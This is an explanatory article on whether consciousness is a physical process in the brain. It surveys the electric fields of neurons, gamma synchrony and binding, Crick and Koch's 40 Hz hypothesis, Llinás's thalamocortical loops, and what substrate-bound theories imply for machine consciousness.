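# Brain rhythms, synchrony and electromagnetic fields as the physical basis of consciousness

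## Brain rhythms, brain fields and the idea that experience is a physical process

Some neuroscientists and philosophers hold that conscious experience is a physical process in the brain, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Their candidates include neurons firing in step, electrical rhythms that span large parts of the brain, and the electromagnetic field that active neurons produce. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when a person tastes coffee.

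The opposing view is that only a system's organisation matters to whether it has a mind. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, recalls that this seemed natural late in the last century because physically different systems can share an organisation, so ordinary computer hardware ought to be able to support a mind. The discussion was hypothetical then, since nobody had built a convincing artificial mind. Systems such as ChatGPT have made it less hypothetical, and some researchers now doubt that physical make-up is irrelevant. Whether they are right depends partly on how the brain's electricity works, which physiologists understand fairly well, and partly on a philosophical step that is still disputed.

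### How neurons produce electric fields

A neuron is a cell with branching inputs, called dendrites, and a long output fibre, called the axon. Its membrane keeps the inside at a different voltage from the outside. Signals from other cells raise or lower this voltage, and once it passes a threshold, the neuron fires. Sodium ions rush in, potassium ions then flow out, and a brief pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon. At the end of the axon, the spike triggers the release of chemicals across a narrow gap, the synapse, and these open channels in the next neuron's membrane. A spike lasts less than two milliseconds. *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* gives its size as tens of millivolts inside the cell and only tens to hundreds of microvolts outside.

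The small voltages outside the cell are where brain fields come from. Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012), in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, explain the steps. When positive ions enter a dendrite at a synapse, they leave the surrounding fluid slightly negative at that spot. Charge has to balance, so an equal current flows back out of the cell somewhere else along its length. The neuron now has a negative region and a positive region outside it, which makes it a small dipole. For a single point of current in uniform tissue, the voltage at a distance r is

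V = I / (4πσr),

where I is the current and σ is the conductivity of the tissue. Doubling the distance halves the voltage. A dipole's voltage drops to a quarter, because its two ends largely cancel when seen from afar. Contributions from different cells simply add.

A fine electrode inside the tissue records that sum from many cells, and neuroscientists call the recording the local field potential. The name conflates this measurement with the physical things behind it, the electric and magnetic fields. Hales and Pockett (2014) distinguish the two in *The relationship between local field potentials (LFPs) and the electromagnetic fields*. The electric field at a point is how steeply voltage changes from place to place. Anyone who identifies experience with a field means the field itself, whether or not an electrode is measuring it.

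Spikes involve the strongest currents, but synaptic currents usually dominate the recording because they are slow enough to overlap, whereas spikes are so short that neighbouring ones seldom coincide. In *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG*, Brake and Khadra (2025) simulated an entire brain with each cell firing 100 spikes per second, out of step with the others. Even at this unrealistically high rate, the spikes' signal at the scalp barely reached the noise floor of a good amplifier.

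The strength of the field also depends on how neurons are shaped and arranged. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, contains many pyramidal cells whose main dendrites lie parallel, so their dipoles point the same way and add up. But alignment alone does not produce a strong field. Buzsáki and his co-authors give the example of the cerebellum, which has a very regular structure but very weak fields, because its neurons mostly work locally rather than in large cooperating groups. When something outside the cerebellum synchronizes its cells, large signals appear.

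### What reaches the scalp

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The signal spreads through fluid, skull and skin before it reaches them, and each electrode averages activity across at least ten square centimetres of cortex. Local field potentials are typically about ten times larger than their EEG counterparts, according to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields produced by the same activity. The skull hardly distorts these fields, but Hari and Salmelin (2012), in *Magnetoencephalography*, put their strength at 10 to 100 femtotesla, at least a hundred million times weaker than the Earth's field. MEG responds best to currents that run parallel to the skull, mainly in the walls of the brain's folds, while EEG also detects currents that point straight outwards. Hari and Parkkonen (2015),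 in *The brain timewise*, estimate that tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons must be active together to produce a measurable MEG signal.

These methods have two limits that affect any claim about consciousness based on them. Different arrangements of sources inside the head can produce exactly the same pattern at the scalp, so researchers cannot locate the sources from a recording without further assumptions. Currents also spread through tissue, so two distant electrodes may pick up the same source. Their signals then rise and fall together even though the brain areas beneath them are not interacting.

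### Frequency, phase and the named bands

An oscillation, or rhythm, is a repeating rise and fall in the electrical activity of a group of neurons. Its frequency is the number of cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), its amplitude is the height of the wave, and its phase is the point in the cycle reached at a given moment. Two groups of neurons are in synchrony when the timing between them stays fixed, often because they are active at the same moment in each cycle. Early theories of consciousness centred on 40 Hz. A cycle at that frequency lasts 25 milliseconds, so synchronous activity has to be timed to within a few milliseconds.

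Researchers divide the frequency range into bands with Greek names. The limits below come from *EEG and MEG* (Lopes da Silva, 2013), and the cycle lengths are calculated from them.

| Band | Frequency (Hz) | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.2–3.5 | 5 s to 0.29 s |
| Theta | 4–7.5 | 250 to 133 ms |
| Alpha | 8–13 | 125 to 77 ms |
| Beta | 14–30 | 71 to 33 ms |
| Gamma | 30–90 | 33 to 11 ms |

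Lopes da Silva calls these limits artificial because researchers set them before anyone knew the mechanisms. The limits also vary between sources. An international clinical glossary, Kane et al. (2017), likewise puts alpha at 8 to 13 Hz, but *Functional analysis within latent states* uses 7 to 14 Hz, and many researchers extend gamma to 100 Hz. Activity within a band is not enough to show a rhythm, because brain signals contain some power at every frequency, with more at low frequencies. Only a distinct peak in the spectrum shows an oscillation.

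### Why a strong field is a sign of synchrony

Suppose 10,000 cells each contribute a wave of the same frequency and height 1 at an electrode. If the waves are in phase, their peaks coincide and the sum has height 10,000.

If 10,000 cells, each with a signal of amplitude 1, oscillate with random phases, the peaks of some meet the troughs of others and most of the signal cancels. Squaring the sum shows how much survives. The square contains 10,000 terms in which a cell's signal is multiplied by itself, each equal to 1, plus a term for every pair of different cells, equal to the cosine of the phase difference between them. With random phases the cosines average to zero, which leaves 10,000, and its square root is 100. The same cells, each just as active, therefore produce a signal of size 10,000 when they are in phase but typically only 100 when their phases are random, which is what 100 cells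 in phase would produce.

Real neurons fall between the extremes. In *Frequency Dependence of Signal Power and Spatial Reach*, Łęski, Lindén and colleagues (2013) model the local field potential with the same rule, plus a term for partial correlation. For N equal sources with average correlation c, the square of the sum is N + N(N − 1)c. An average correlation of only 0.01 among the 10,000 cells gives a signal of about 1,000, ten times the random case. Correlation also changes which cells the electrode records. In the simplified model of Lindén, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2011), in *How local is the local field potential?*, cells contribute substantially at any distance if they are uniformly correlated, but only near the electrode if they are uncorrelated.

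Brake, Duc and colleagues (2024), in *A neurophysiological basis for aperiodic EEG and the background spectral trend*, calculated that if the 16 billion neurons of the whole cortex were uncorrelated, they could not produce a detectable EEG under any realistic settings. Their signal would be about four orders of magnitude weaker than real recordings. Correlations peaking at 0.06 to 0.12 between near neighbours would close the gap, and they found that a simulated network with no built-in rhythm could produce correlations of that size. A strong field is therefore good evidence that many nearby cells are active together, but much weaker evidence that their activity is precisely timed, or that they are oscillating at all.

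Synchronous activity tends to produce strong fields, so if experience correlates with synchrony, it will tend to correlate with strong fields too. A correlation that supports one theory therefore tends to support its rival, and it may support neither. *Oscillations and Spike Entrainment*, a review of the subject, treats most field potentials as consequences rather than causes of communication between neurons. Whether fields also influence neurons without a synapse (ephaptic coupling) is a question for experiments.

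### The binding problem

A red square beside a green circle looks plainly different from a green square beside a red circle. Some cells in the visual system respond mainly to colour and others, elsewhere, mainly to shape. In a simplified description, the same four groups of cells are active for both displays: the ones for red, green, square and circle. A list of active groups therefore can't fully explain the difference, because it leaves out which colour goes with which shape.

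The binding problem is how features processed in different parts of the brain come together in one experience. One possible answer is that timing links them. If the cells for "red" and "square" fire together, and those for "green" and "circle" fire together at another point in the rhythm's cycle, the timing matches each color with its shape. In the late twentieth century, Rodolfo Llinás, Wolf Singer and others proposed that gamma rhythms play this kind of role. Godfrey-Smith describes the proposal as still very controversial.

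The harder part of the problem is explaining why the viewer has a single experience that includes both shapes, the hum of the room and the pressure of the chair. Pairing colours with shapes correctly doesn't explain this, since a spreadsheet can do it and nobody supposes that a spreadsheet sees them. Field theorists mostly try to explain the single experience, reasoning that a field is already one thing spread through space, while neurons are many separate things.

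### From "accompanies" to "is"

If experiments found a brain process that occurred whenever a person had a certain experience, neuroscientists would call it a neural correlate of consciousness. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (Sattin, Magnani and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the minimum neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for a specific conscious percept. That definition leaves open how the process relates to the experience. The process might cause the experience, or it might be the experience itself. It might also be something the brain needs in order to run, or a byproduct of whatever is responsible for the experience, which Godfrey-Smith compares to the hum of an old computer.

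The last option is identity theory, the view that a type of mental state is the same thing as a type of physical state or process. U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended it in the 1950s, using lightning as one of their examples. Identifying lightning with an electrical discharge was justified because the discharge explains the flash, its path and its timing, so there is no need to posit lightning as a separate thing. Correlation alone was not enough, since thunder also accompanies the discharge but is not the same thing as it. To justify identifying experience with a rhythm or field, researchers would similarly have to show that the rhythm or field is present when experience is present and absent when experience is absent, and that its structure fits what people experience.

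Critics object that even a perfect match between a brain process and experience would not explain why the process feels like anything. Identity theorists answer that identities can be supported by evidence but not explained further, so it makes sense to ask how we know that water is H2O, but not what makes H2O water. Philosophers commonly find this reply hard to dismiss but unsatisfying, because chemistry explains why a mass of H2O flows and freezes, and no one has similarly explained why an electromagnetic field would feel like a toothache.

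Functionalists reject the identity for another reason: they think having a mind depends on how a system's states are causally organised, whatever the system is made of. They define pain as whatever state is caused by bodily damage and in turn causes wincing, avoidance and the wish for it to stop. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that an octopus may well feel pain even though its nervous system is very unlike ours, so pain can hardly be one particular state of a human brain. This objection is strong against a theory about a specifically human circuit but weaker against one about rhythms or fields, since octopuses have brain rhythms similar to ours and fields arise wherever charges move.

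A functionalist can also accept every correlation that the physical theorists report, and treat synchrony as the brain's way of implementing an organisation that a chip could implement differently. It therefore matters a great deal for machines whether a brain process is experience or only accompanies it. If the process is experience, any system that lacks it has no experience, whereas if it only accompanies experience in humans, we can't infer anything from it about a system built differently.

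### Three meanings of "substrate-bound"

A theory is substrate-bound if it makes consciousness depend on a particular physical medium or process, so that running the right program is not enough. People use the label for claims that rule out very different things.

The most restrictive claim is that experience needs living tissue, with cells that feed and maintain themselves. On that view, no machine could be conscious unless it were also alive. A more permissive claim is that experience needs some physical property that brains have and other materials could have too, such as an electromagnetic field of the right form. Nothing in the physics of fields limits them to living things.

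Godfrey-Smith instead makes a claim about dynamics. He defends a form of biological naturalism, the view that the biological details of nervous systems might make a difference to whether something has a mind. He argues that a brain's activity depends on its make-up, so the activity inside a computer is different, however it is programmed. He does not think that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness because of their materials. A computer can fairly easily reproduce the passage of spikes through a network. It is harder to reproduce the movement of ions back and forth across billions of membranes, in rhythms that affect the spikes and respond to them. A program can model those rhythms without the machine having any. Suitable hardware would need something resembling membranes, and parts whose size and shape affected the rhythms, but it might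 not need to be fully alive.

The claim about dynamics is closer to functionalism than it looks. A functionalist, who thinks only organisation matters, could count the continuous rise and fall of voltage as part of that organisation and agree that present computers lack it. The disagreement would then be about how finely to describe a brain, and neither carbon nor water would have a special role.

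Most theories that identify experience with rhythms, synchrony or fields hold that it depends on either a physical property or a system's dynamics. Proponents who deny that a conventional digital chip, in which clocked transistors store and update numbers, is conscious usually object to that kind of hardware and leave open the possibility that another kind of machine could be conscious.

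## Synchronous gamma activity as the basis of unified experience

The idea that the brain uses timing to mark which colour goes with which shape came from theory, several years before anyone had recordings to support it. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) objected that the usual account of the brain, in which each active cell stands for some feature, had "no way to express relations between active cells". A separate cell for every combination of features would be one remedy, but ten colours, ten shapes, ten directions of motion and ten positions would then require 10,000 cells, compared with 40 if each cell handled one feature and something else recorded the grouping.

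Von der Malsburg proposed instead that cells responding to the same object fire in a correlated pattern. In his proposal, synapses adjust within a fraction of a second, conducting between cells that fire together and closing between cells that don't. Von der Malsburg and Schneider (1986) simulated a version of this for hearing. When two people talk at once, the frequencies in one voice grow louder and softer together, while those in the other voice follow a different pattern. In the model, cells responding to frequencies that varied together came to fire in synchrony with each other and out of synchrony with the rest.

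The fast-switching synapses were still speculative when Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed the idea in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990). Nobody had observed them, although researchers had already recorded the correlated firing.

### Recordings from cat visual cortex

Many neurons in the early visual cortex respond best to an edge at one angle moving in one direction. *Stimulus-specific neuronal oscillations in orientation columns of cat visual cortex* (Gray and Singer, 1989) reported that when a bar of light at that angle moved in that direction across the part of a cat's visual field to which the neurons responded, their chance of firing rose and fell about 40 times a second, closely in step with the local field potential at the same electrode. Gray and Singer found no such rhythm in the part of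 the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, which suggested that the cortex generated it.

Binding also requires synchrony between cells that are far apart. Crick and Koch describe an experiment from the same laboratory on two groups of cells about 7 millimetres apart. A single long bar crossing both groups' parts of the visual field produced strongly correlated rhythms at about 50 Hz, while two shorter, separate bars produced much weaker correlation. A moving bar stimulated each group in both cases, so the difference seemed to reflect whether the two stimuli belonged to one object.

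Most of these cats were lightly anaesthetised, and Crick and Koch acknowledged that nobody knew how aware the animals were. Similar rhythms appeared in alert cats, so the anaesthetic did not create them. But if the anaesthetised cats were unconscious, gamma synchrony in the early visual cortex can occur without experience.

### How excitation and inhibition produce the rhythm

A gamma rhythm can arise without a pacemaker, from two kinds of cell that most patches of cortex contain. Excitatory cells send signals that make other cells more likely to fire, and inhibitory cells send signals that make them less likely to.

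1. A stimulus drives the excitatory cells, which fire and excite the inhibitory cells nearby.
2. The inhibitory cells fire a few milliseconds later. Each one contacts many excitatory cells, so together they silence most of the group at nearly the same moment.
3. With the excitatory cells silent, the inhibitory cells lose their own input and stop firing. The inhibition they have already caused fades over the next ten or twenty milliseconds.
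4. Once it has faded enough, the excitatory cells fire again and the cycle repeats.

A simple model shows why the cells end up firing together. Suppose inhibition starts at strength G and decays exponentially with a time constant τ, and that a cell fires when the inhibition has dropped to the level of its own drive, D. The waiting time is then

t = τ ln(G/D).

If τ is 10 milliseconds and G is eight times D, the cell fires after about 21 milliseconds. If the excitatory cells take another 4 milliseconds to trigger the next round of inhibition, the full cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, which is a frequency of 40 Hz. A cell with 10 per cent more drive fires only about 1 millisecond earlier, so cells that share the same inhibition and have similar inputs fire almost together. A cell with half the drive would fire 7 milliseconds later than the others, but the next wave of inhibition arrives first and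 keeps it silent.

### Why spikes that arrive together have more effect

Each spike that reaches an excitatory synapse raises the receiving cell's voltage slightly, and the rise then leaks away. Suppose each spike adds 0.5 millivolts, the rise decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and the cell fires at 15 millivolts above its resting level. Forty spikes arriving at once add 20 millivolts, and the cell fires. If the same forty are spread evenly over a 25-millisecond cycle, the earlier rises leak away as the later ones arrive, so the voltage stays around 8 millivolts above rest and the cell doesn't fire.

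The advantage of synchrony depends on how strong the input is. With eighty spikes per cycle, even scattered arrivals would hold the cell at about 16 millivolts, enough to make it fire. Synchrony matters most when the inputs are too weak to fire the cell otherwise. The effect also depends on which cells receive the input, since a synchronous volley that mainly excites inhibitory cells could reduce activity in the target area.

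Pascal Fries, who had worked with Singer on cats, extended this mechanism in 2005 under the name communication through coherence, and revised it in 2015. He added the receiving group's own rhythm, which makes its cells easy to excite for a few milliseconds in each cycle, after inhibition has faded and before it returns. Spikes that arrive in that interval get through, while those that arrive during inhibition have little effect. Two groups can therefore communicate effectively if they keep a phase relation that allows for the time spikes take to travel between them, but a third group with equally good connections and the wrong timing can't. In models by Christoph Börgers and Nancy Kopell, a rhythmic input can also set the timing of the receiving group's rhythm, so that competing inputs arrive during inhibition.

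In Fries's proposal, ordinary inhibition performs much of the function that von der Malsburg had assigned to switching synapses. Evidence from awake macaques gives the proposal some support. Neurons carrying information about an attended stimulus show stronger gamma synchrony, and the animals respond faster when that synchrony is stronger. But the proposal concerns how signals travel in the brain, and signals that never reach awareness also have to travel. A theory of consciousness therefore needs a further claim about what the synchrony does.

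### Crick and Koch's theory of visual awareness

Crick and Koch suggested in 1990 that attention first selects one object, perhaps using a map of how much each location stands out from its surroundings. In their account, feedback then synchronizes the cells that respond to the object's colour, shape and motion, probably at 40 to 70 Hz. Because synchronous spikes have more effect, these cells activate working memory, which can hold a few items for several seconds, and the person becomes aware of the object.

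Crick and Koch argued for synchrony partly by elimination. They knew of no single brain area whose neurons corresponded to everything a person sees, and people can see far more possible objects than the brain could have dedicated cells for. They reasoned that awareness of an object must therefore involve cells in many places, and that something must unite those cells quickly and briefly, even for combinations the person has never met before. Synchrony could do this, and it might also explain why people can attend to only a few things at once, since only a few separate rhythms may be able to coexist. For instance, if each group's spikes occupied 5 milliseconds of a 25-millisecond cycle, there would be room for five groups.

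Some evidence also came from anaesthesia. A click normally sets off four to six cycles of a wave at about 40 Hz in a person's EEG, and other researchers had reported that the wave vanished when anaesthetics removed consciousness. Crick and Koch wanted much more work on this. They also admitted that they had no experimental support for the idea that 40 Hz rhythms activate working memory, which was their link between synchrony and awareness.

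Crick and Koch's 1990 theory was narrower than its reputation, because it did not attribute all visual experience to gamma synchrony. They thought that familiar combinations, such as the letters of a well-known alphabet, might not need synchrony to bind them because learning had already connected the relevant cells. They also suspected that people have a "fleeting awareness" of the whole visual scene, which lasts a fraction of a second and does not involve binding new combinations. They proposed this fleeting awareness to explain why the rest of the world doesn't seem empty when a person attends to one object. The theory became known as the "40 Hz hypothesis" and helped to revive the scientific study of consciousness, according to *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness*, a review of later research.

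### Experiments on perception

To test the theory, researchers needed cases in which perception changes while the stimulus stays the same. Crick and Koch recommended binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the viewer's perception switches between them every second or so. They noted that in monkeys, most neurons in the first visual area kept responding to the unchanging images, and only some changed their firing with what the animal apparently saw. Firing rates in that area were therefore a poor guide to perception.

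An experiment on cats with a squint from early life gave better support for synchrony. These cats do not combine the signals from their two eyes, and perceive them alternately. In 1997 Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues recorded from the first visual area of awake cats, first with a pattern shown to one eye and then with different patterns shown to both (*Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception*). The patterns moved, and the cats' eyes followed whichever one they were perceiving. When the second pattern appeared, neurons responding to the pattern the cat continued to see became more synchronized, with a more regular gamma rhythm, while those responding to the suppressed pattern became less synchronized. Firing rates did not show matching changes. This is strong evidence that synchrony can carry information about perception that firing rates lack,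 though it comes from animals with unusual vision and from neurons in a single area.

In a 1999 study, Eugenio Rodriguez and colleagues examined synchrony across the whole human scalp. Ten people viewed high-contrast pictures that looked like faces when upright and like meaningless patches when upside down, according to *Synchrony and "Perception's Shadow"* (2006), a summary of the work. *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?* reports that distant electrodes synchronized at around 40 Hz about 200 milliseconds after an upright face appeared, but not after an inverted picture. This synchrony then broke up, and the electrodes synchronized again when people responded.

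Inverting a picture leaves its patches and overall brightness unchanged, so simple visual differences are unlikely to explain the result. But people looking at an inverted picture are still conscious of the patches, even though they don't recognise a face. The experiment therefore links long-distance synchrony to combining parts into a meaningful whole, which supports binding more directly than it supports a theory of consciousness. Synchrony also returned when people responded, so it can't be specific to seeing.

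Binocular rivalry in people avoids part of this difficulty, because the viewer sees a complete image before and after each switch. Sam Doesburg, Keiichi Kitajo and Lawrence Ward reported in 2005 that gamma-band synchrony increased before perception switched from one image to the other. This timing is evidence against synchrony being merely an effect of the new percept. But synchrony may not be the new experience, since a process that helps one image displace another would also be active shortly before the switch. People also have to press a button to report each switch, so researchers can only estimate when the experience changed.

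### Seen and unseen words

In 2007, Melloni, Molina and colleagues made the most direct comparison of conscious and unconscious processing among these studies, in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*. Fifteen people viewed a word for 33 milliseconds, with a mask of squares and diamonds shown for 67 milliseconds before and after it. The researchers made the word visible or invisible by changing the brightness of the masks. About half a second later, a test word appeared, and the participants judged whether it was the same word. They were right 94.5 per cent of the time when the first word was visible and 52.2 per cent when it was invisible, which is no better than guessing.

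The invisible words were still processed for meaning, at least to some degree. In a separate test, 20 people classified a target word as natural or man-made about 15 milliseconds faster if an invisible word before it belonged to the same category. Any difference between the visible and invisible words was therefore less likely to reflect processing in general.

Melloni and colleagues measured synchrony by how consistent the phase difference between two electrodes was from trial to trial. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases at the two electrodes in one of N trials, the phase-locking value is

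PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂))|.

Each trial gives an arrow of length 1 whose angle is the phase difference, and the phase-locking value (PLV) is the length of the average arrow. The PLV is 1 if the phase difference is the same in every trial and close to 0 if the differences are random.

Between 80 and 130 milliseconds after the word appeared, the average PLV at 50 to 57 Hz across all 2,016 pairs of the 64 electrodes was higher for visible words. Local gamma activity had about the same amplitude in both conditions during this interval, so the difference was in coordination between distant regions. Other differences came later, including a larger positive wave in the EEG and stronger theta rhythms over the front of the head while people kept the word in mind.

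Currents spreading from a single source are unlikely to explain this coordination. They would reach all the electrodes at the same instant and affect close neighbours most, whereas the phase differences were widely scattered and synchrony appeared more often between distant electrodes. However, the difference in synchrony only just passed the conventional significance threshold (p = 0.044), and the researchers had picked the time and frequency range by first searching the same data for significant effects, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is.

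Recordings from inside the head support the general pattern. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) recorded from electrodes in the brains of ten patients who viewed briefly flashed words. Words the patients did not see produced gamma activity in several areas, mostly within 300 milliseconds, but no coherent activity over long distances. Words they did see produced long-distance synchrony, though mainly in the slower beta band. *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* reports a similar link for touch. Large-scale synchrony was stronger for weak touches that people noticed than for ones they missed, and gamma synchrony dropped below its starting level after the missed ones.

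### From gamma activity to long-range synchrony

These findings weakened the simplest version of the 40 Hz hypothesis but supported a revised one. If unseen words produce gamma rhythms, local gamma activity can't be sufficient for experience. Long-range synchrony remained a possible basis for experience, and Gaillard and colleagues' results suggested that it might not have to be in the gamma band.

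Crick and Koch (2003) had already written that they no longer considered synchronized firing "a sufficient condition" for the neural correlate of consciousness. In their new framework, neurons form coalitions that compete with each other, and the neurons within a coalition support one another. The winning coalition, which usually lasts for a while, embodies what the person is conscious of. The person perceives features as belonging to the same object because the cells that respond to them belong to the same coalition.

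Crick and Koch now gave synchrony a smaller role, that of helping a new coalition to win. They thought it might be unnecessary once the coalition had won, and compared this to an academic career: "after obtaining tenure, you can relax a little." They also thought it might not occur when a coalition had no competitors, as when an animal sees a single bar in an otherwise empty field. That prediction fits poorly with Gray and Singer's experiments, in which single moving bars had produced the strong rhythms in cats.

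Melloni and colleagues later found brief synchrony, which fits the idea that synchrony starts a conscious episode and need not sustain it. The difference in synchrony between seen and unseen words was significant for only about 50 milliseconds, much less time than it takes to experience a word and remember it for the test. They proposed that early synchrony triggers later processes that stabilise the percept and hold it in memory. They left open whether the synchrony is itself the correlate of experience or whether awareness "emerges only from the entirety of the processes" that follow.

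### A claim about identity or about brain function

None of these researchers clearly claimed that experience is synchronous firing. Von der Malsburg offered a theory of brain function. Melloni and colleagues described early synchrony as "the critical process mediating the access to conscious perception", and something that mediates access to a state is usually distinct from that state.

Crick and Koch came closer to identifying consciousness with neural activity in 1990, but their wording varied. Their basic hypothesis was that consciousness is "correlated with a special type of activity" in some of the cortex's neurons. A few lines later they wrote that it "corresponds to a particular type of activity", which could mean an identity or only a reliable match. They also proposed that the function of consciousness is to present the results of the brain's underlying computations, and added that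 the oscillations "do not themselves encode additional information" beyond joining existing information together. These claims are compatible with functionalism. Crick and Koch deliberately put aside the question of why this activity feels like something.

Field theorists use the same experiments to support a more literal claim. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, identifies consciousness with information in the electromagnetic field that synchronous firing produces, and so predicts that conscious information will correlate with such firing. Crick and Koch made no comparable claim about a physical medium. They objected to the digital computer as a model of the mind because they saw no convincing evidence that brains use precisely coded pulses as computers do. But they attributed the mystery of consciousness partly to people's lack of experience with machines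 whose activity is as complex, fast-changing and parallel as the brain's. Once people could build such machines and understand them in detail, they wrote, "much of the mystery of consciousness may disappear."

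## Loops between thalamus and cortex as the source of consciousness

Gray and Singer's recordings had suggested that the cat's visual cortex produces its gamma rhythm without the thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped structures near the centre of the brain. Signals from every sense except smell pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, and the cortex sends more fibres back to the thalamus than it receives from it. Rodolfo Llinás, a neuroscientist at New York University, nevertheless proposed that consciousness depends on activity circulating through these two-way connections about 40 times a second.

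### The two loops

*Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (2019) recounts that by the middle of the twentieth century, physiologists distinguished two kinds of pathway from thalamus to cortex. Specific pathways carry sensory information, such as signals from the eyes. Non-specific pathways alter the general state of the cortex without directly carrying sensory information. Llinás argued that both kinds of pathway form loops, and that the two kinds of loop have different functions.

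In the specific loop for vision, signals from the eyes excite a relay nucleus in the thalamus, whose cells excite the middle layers of the visual cortex. Cells in the deepest layer of the cortex then send signals back to the relay nucleus. They also excite the reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, which briefly silences the relay cells, helping to time their next round of firing. Hearing and touch have their own loops through other relay nuclei.

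The non-specific loop passes through the intralaminar nuclei, small groups of cells in the central thalamus. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* (2024) describes the central thalamus as an intermediary between the brainstem's arousal systems and the cortex. Fibres from the intralaminar nuclei spread across much of the cortex, many ending in its outermost layer, and cells deep in the cortex send signals back. Llinás and Ribary (1993), in *Coherent 40-Hz oscillation characterizes dream state in humans*, proposed that the specific loops supply the content of cognition and the non-specific loop supplies the timing that unifies it.

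The effects of brain damage give this idea some support. Someone who loses the visual relay nuclei on both sides goes blind but stays conscious, whereas a small injury to the central thalamus on both sides can cause a coma. *Binding binding*, which rates Llinás's model among the best available, also stresses that relatively small injuries can abolish consciousness. But such injuries often damage nearby arousal pathways too, and we would expect a coma whether the central thalamus binds experience together or only keeps the cortex awake.

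### Coincidence in cortical cells

The two loops meet in the cortex's pyramidal cells. Many of these cells have a long main dendrite that rises from a deep layer to the surface, so specific signals reach the cell lower down and non-specific signals reach it at the top. Llinás proposed that the cell responds strongly only when both arrive together.

Suppose each loop's input raises the cell's voltage by 9 millivolts, the rise decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and the cell fires at 15 millivolts above rest. Neither input can fire the cell alone. If the second arrives t milliseconds after the first, the voltage peaks at

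9 + 9e^(−t/10),

which reaches 15 only if t is less than about 4 milliseconds. A cell like this therefore reports that some sensory content coincided with the shared rhythm.

In 2002 Llinás, Elena Leznik and Francisco Urbano tested the mechanism in slices of mouse brain that preserved the connections between thalamus and cortex. They stimulated a specific nucleus for touch and one of the intralaminar nuclei, separately and together, and recorded the response with a voltage-sensitive dye. Joint stimulation produced a larger response in the cortex's output layer than the sum of the two separate responses, including when they stimulated at about 40 Hz. Cortical tissue can evidently detect when the two inputs coincide, but experiments on brain slices can't show whether this detection produces consciousness.

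In this theory, colours, sounds and touches each have a specific loop, so nothing in those loops joins them into a single experience. The non-specific loop reaches all the areas involved and gives them a common rhythm. In each cycle, cells whose sensory input coincides with that rhythm fire together and send signals back to the thalamus, which sustains the pattern. Everything picked out in the same cycle belongs to the same moment of experience. Consciousness would then be a rapid series of separate moments, even though it seems continuous.

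Marc Joliot, Ribary and Llinás looked for these moments in 1994 by playing people pairs of clicks. When the clicks were less than about 12 to 15 milliseconds apart, people heard one click and MEG showed one 40 Hz response. With longer gaps they heard two clicks, and a second response appeared. The brain rhythm closely matched what people heard. But people can detect a silence of only two or three milliseconds in continuous noise, so hearing as a whole can't be limited to steps of 12 milliseconds.

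### Steady firing and bursting

Llinás's theory also has an explanation for why consciousness disappears in deep sleep, based on an earlier discovery about single cells. In the early 1980s, Henrik Jahnsen and Llinás found in slices of guinea pig thalamus that the same cell can fire in two ways, depending on its resting voltage.

When the inside of the cell is at roughly −55 millivolts, the cell fires single spikes, a pattern physiologists call tonic firing. Stronger input produces more spikes, so the cell passes on a fairly faithful record of what it receives.

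When the cell's voltage stays below about −65 millivolts, a set of inactive calcium channels recovers. The next small input opens them, and calcium flows in. This raises the cell's voltage for some tens of milliseconds, during which the cell fires a rapid burst of spikes. The channels then become inactive again and need about 100 milliseconds at a low voltage to recover.

A burst looks much the same whether the input was weak or strong, so the cortex receives little information about the stimulus. The recovery time also limits such a cell to about ten bursts a second, too slow for a loop that runs at 40 Hz. In deep sleep, the brainstem releases less of the chemicals that keep thalamic cells at a higher voltage. Their voltage falls into the range where they burst, and the thalamus and cortex settle into slow rhythms together. In *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical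 applications*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe how anaesthetics such as propofol have a related effect by strengthening inhibition, which greatly reduces thalamic firing and so keeps sensory signals from reaching the cortex.

Bursting does not always go with unconsciousness, though. In 1999 Llinás, Ribary and colleagues argued that bursting in part of the thalamus causes the symptoms of awake patients with tinnitus, chronic pain or Parkinson's disease. On their account, bursting adds something unpleasant to these patients' conscious experience, so its link with unconsciousness must depend on how much of the thalamus is bursting.

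### The 40 Hz rhythm in dreams

In REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and the most vivid dreams, thalamic cells largely return to tonic firing. If the theory is right, the 40 Hz rhythm should return too. Llinás and Ribary tested this with MEG recordings from five healthy adults. They found strong, coherent 40 Hz activity while the participants were awake and in REM sleep, but very little in deep sleep.

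In both waking and REM sleep, the rhythm peaked at different times at the front and back of the head, at most 12 to 13 milliseconds apart. That is half of a 25-millisecond cycle, so the areas furthest apart would be active at opposite points in the rhythm. Llinás pictured a wave sweeping across the cortex once per cycle, in which case the contents of one experience would occur within the same sweep rather than at the same instant.

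The difference between waking and dreaming lay in how the rhythm responded to sounds. Llinás and Ribary found that a sound reset the rhythm when people were awake, but not in REM sleep or deep sleep. After a reset, the next peaks came at a fixed time after the sound. Researchers can detect this by averaging many recordings, because the waves are in phase and don't cancel.

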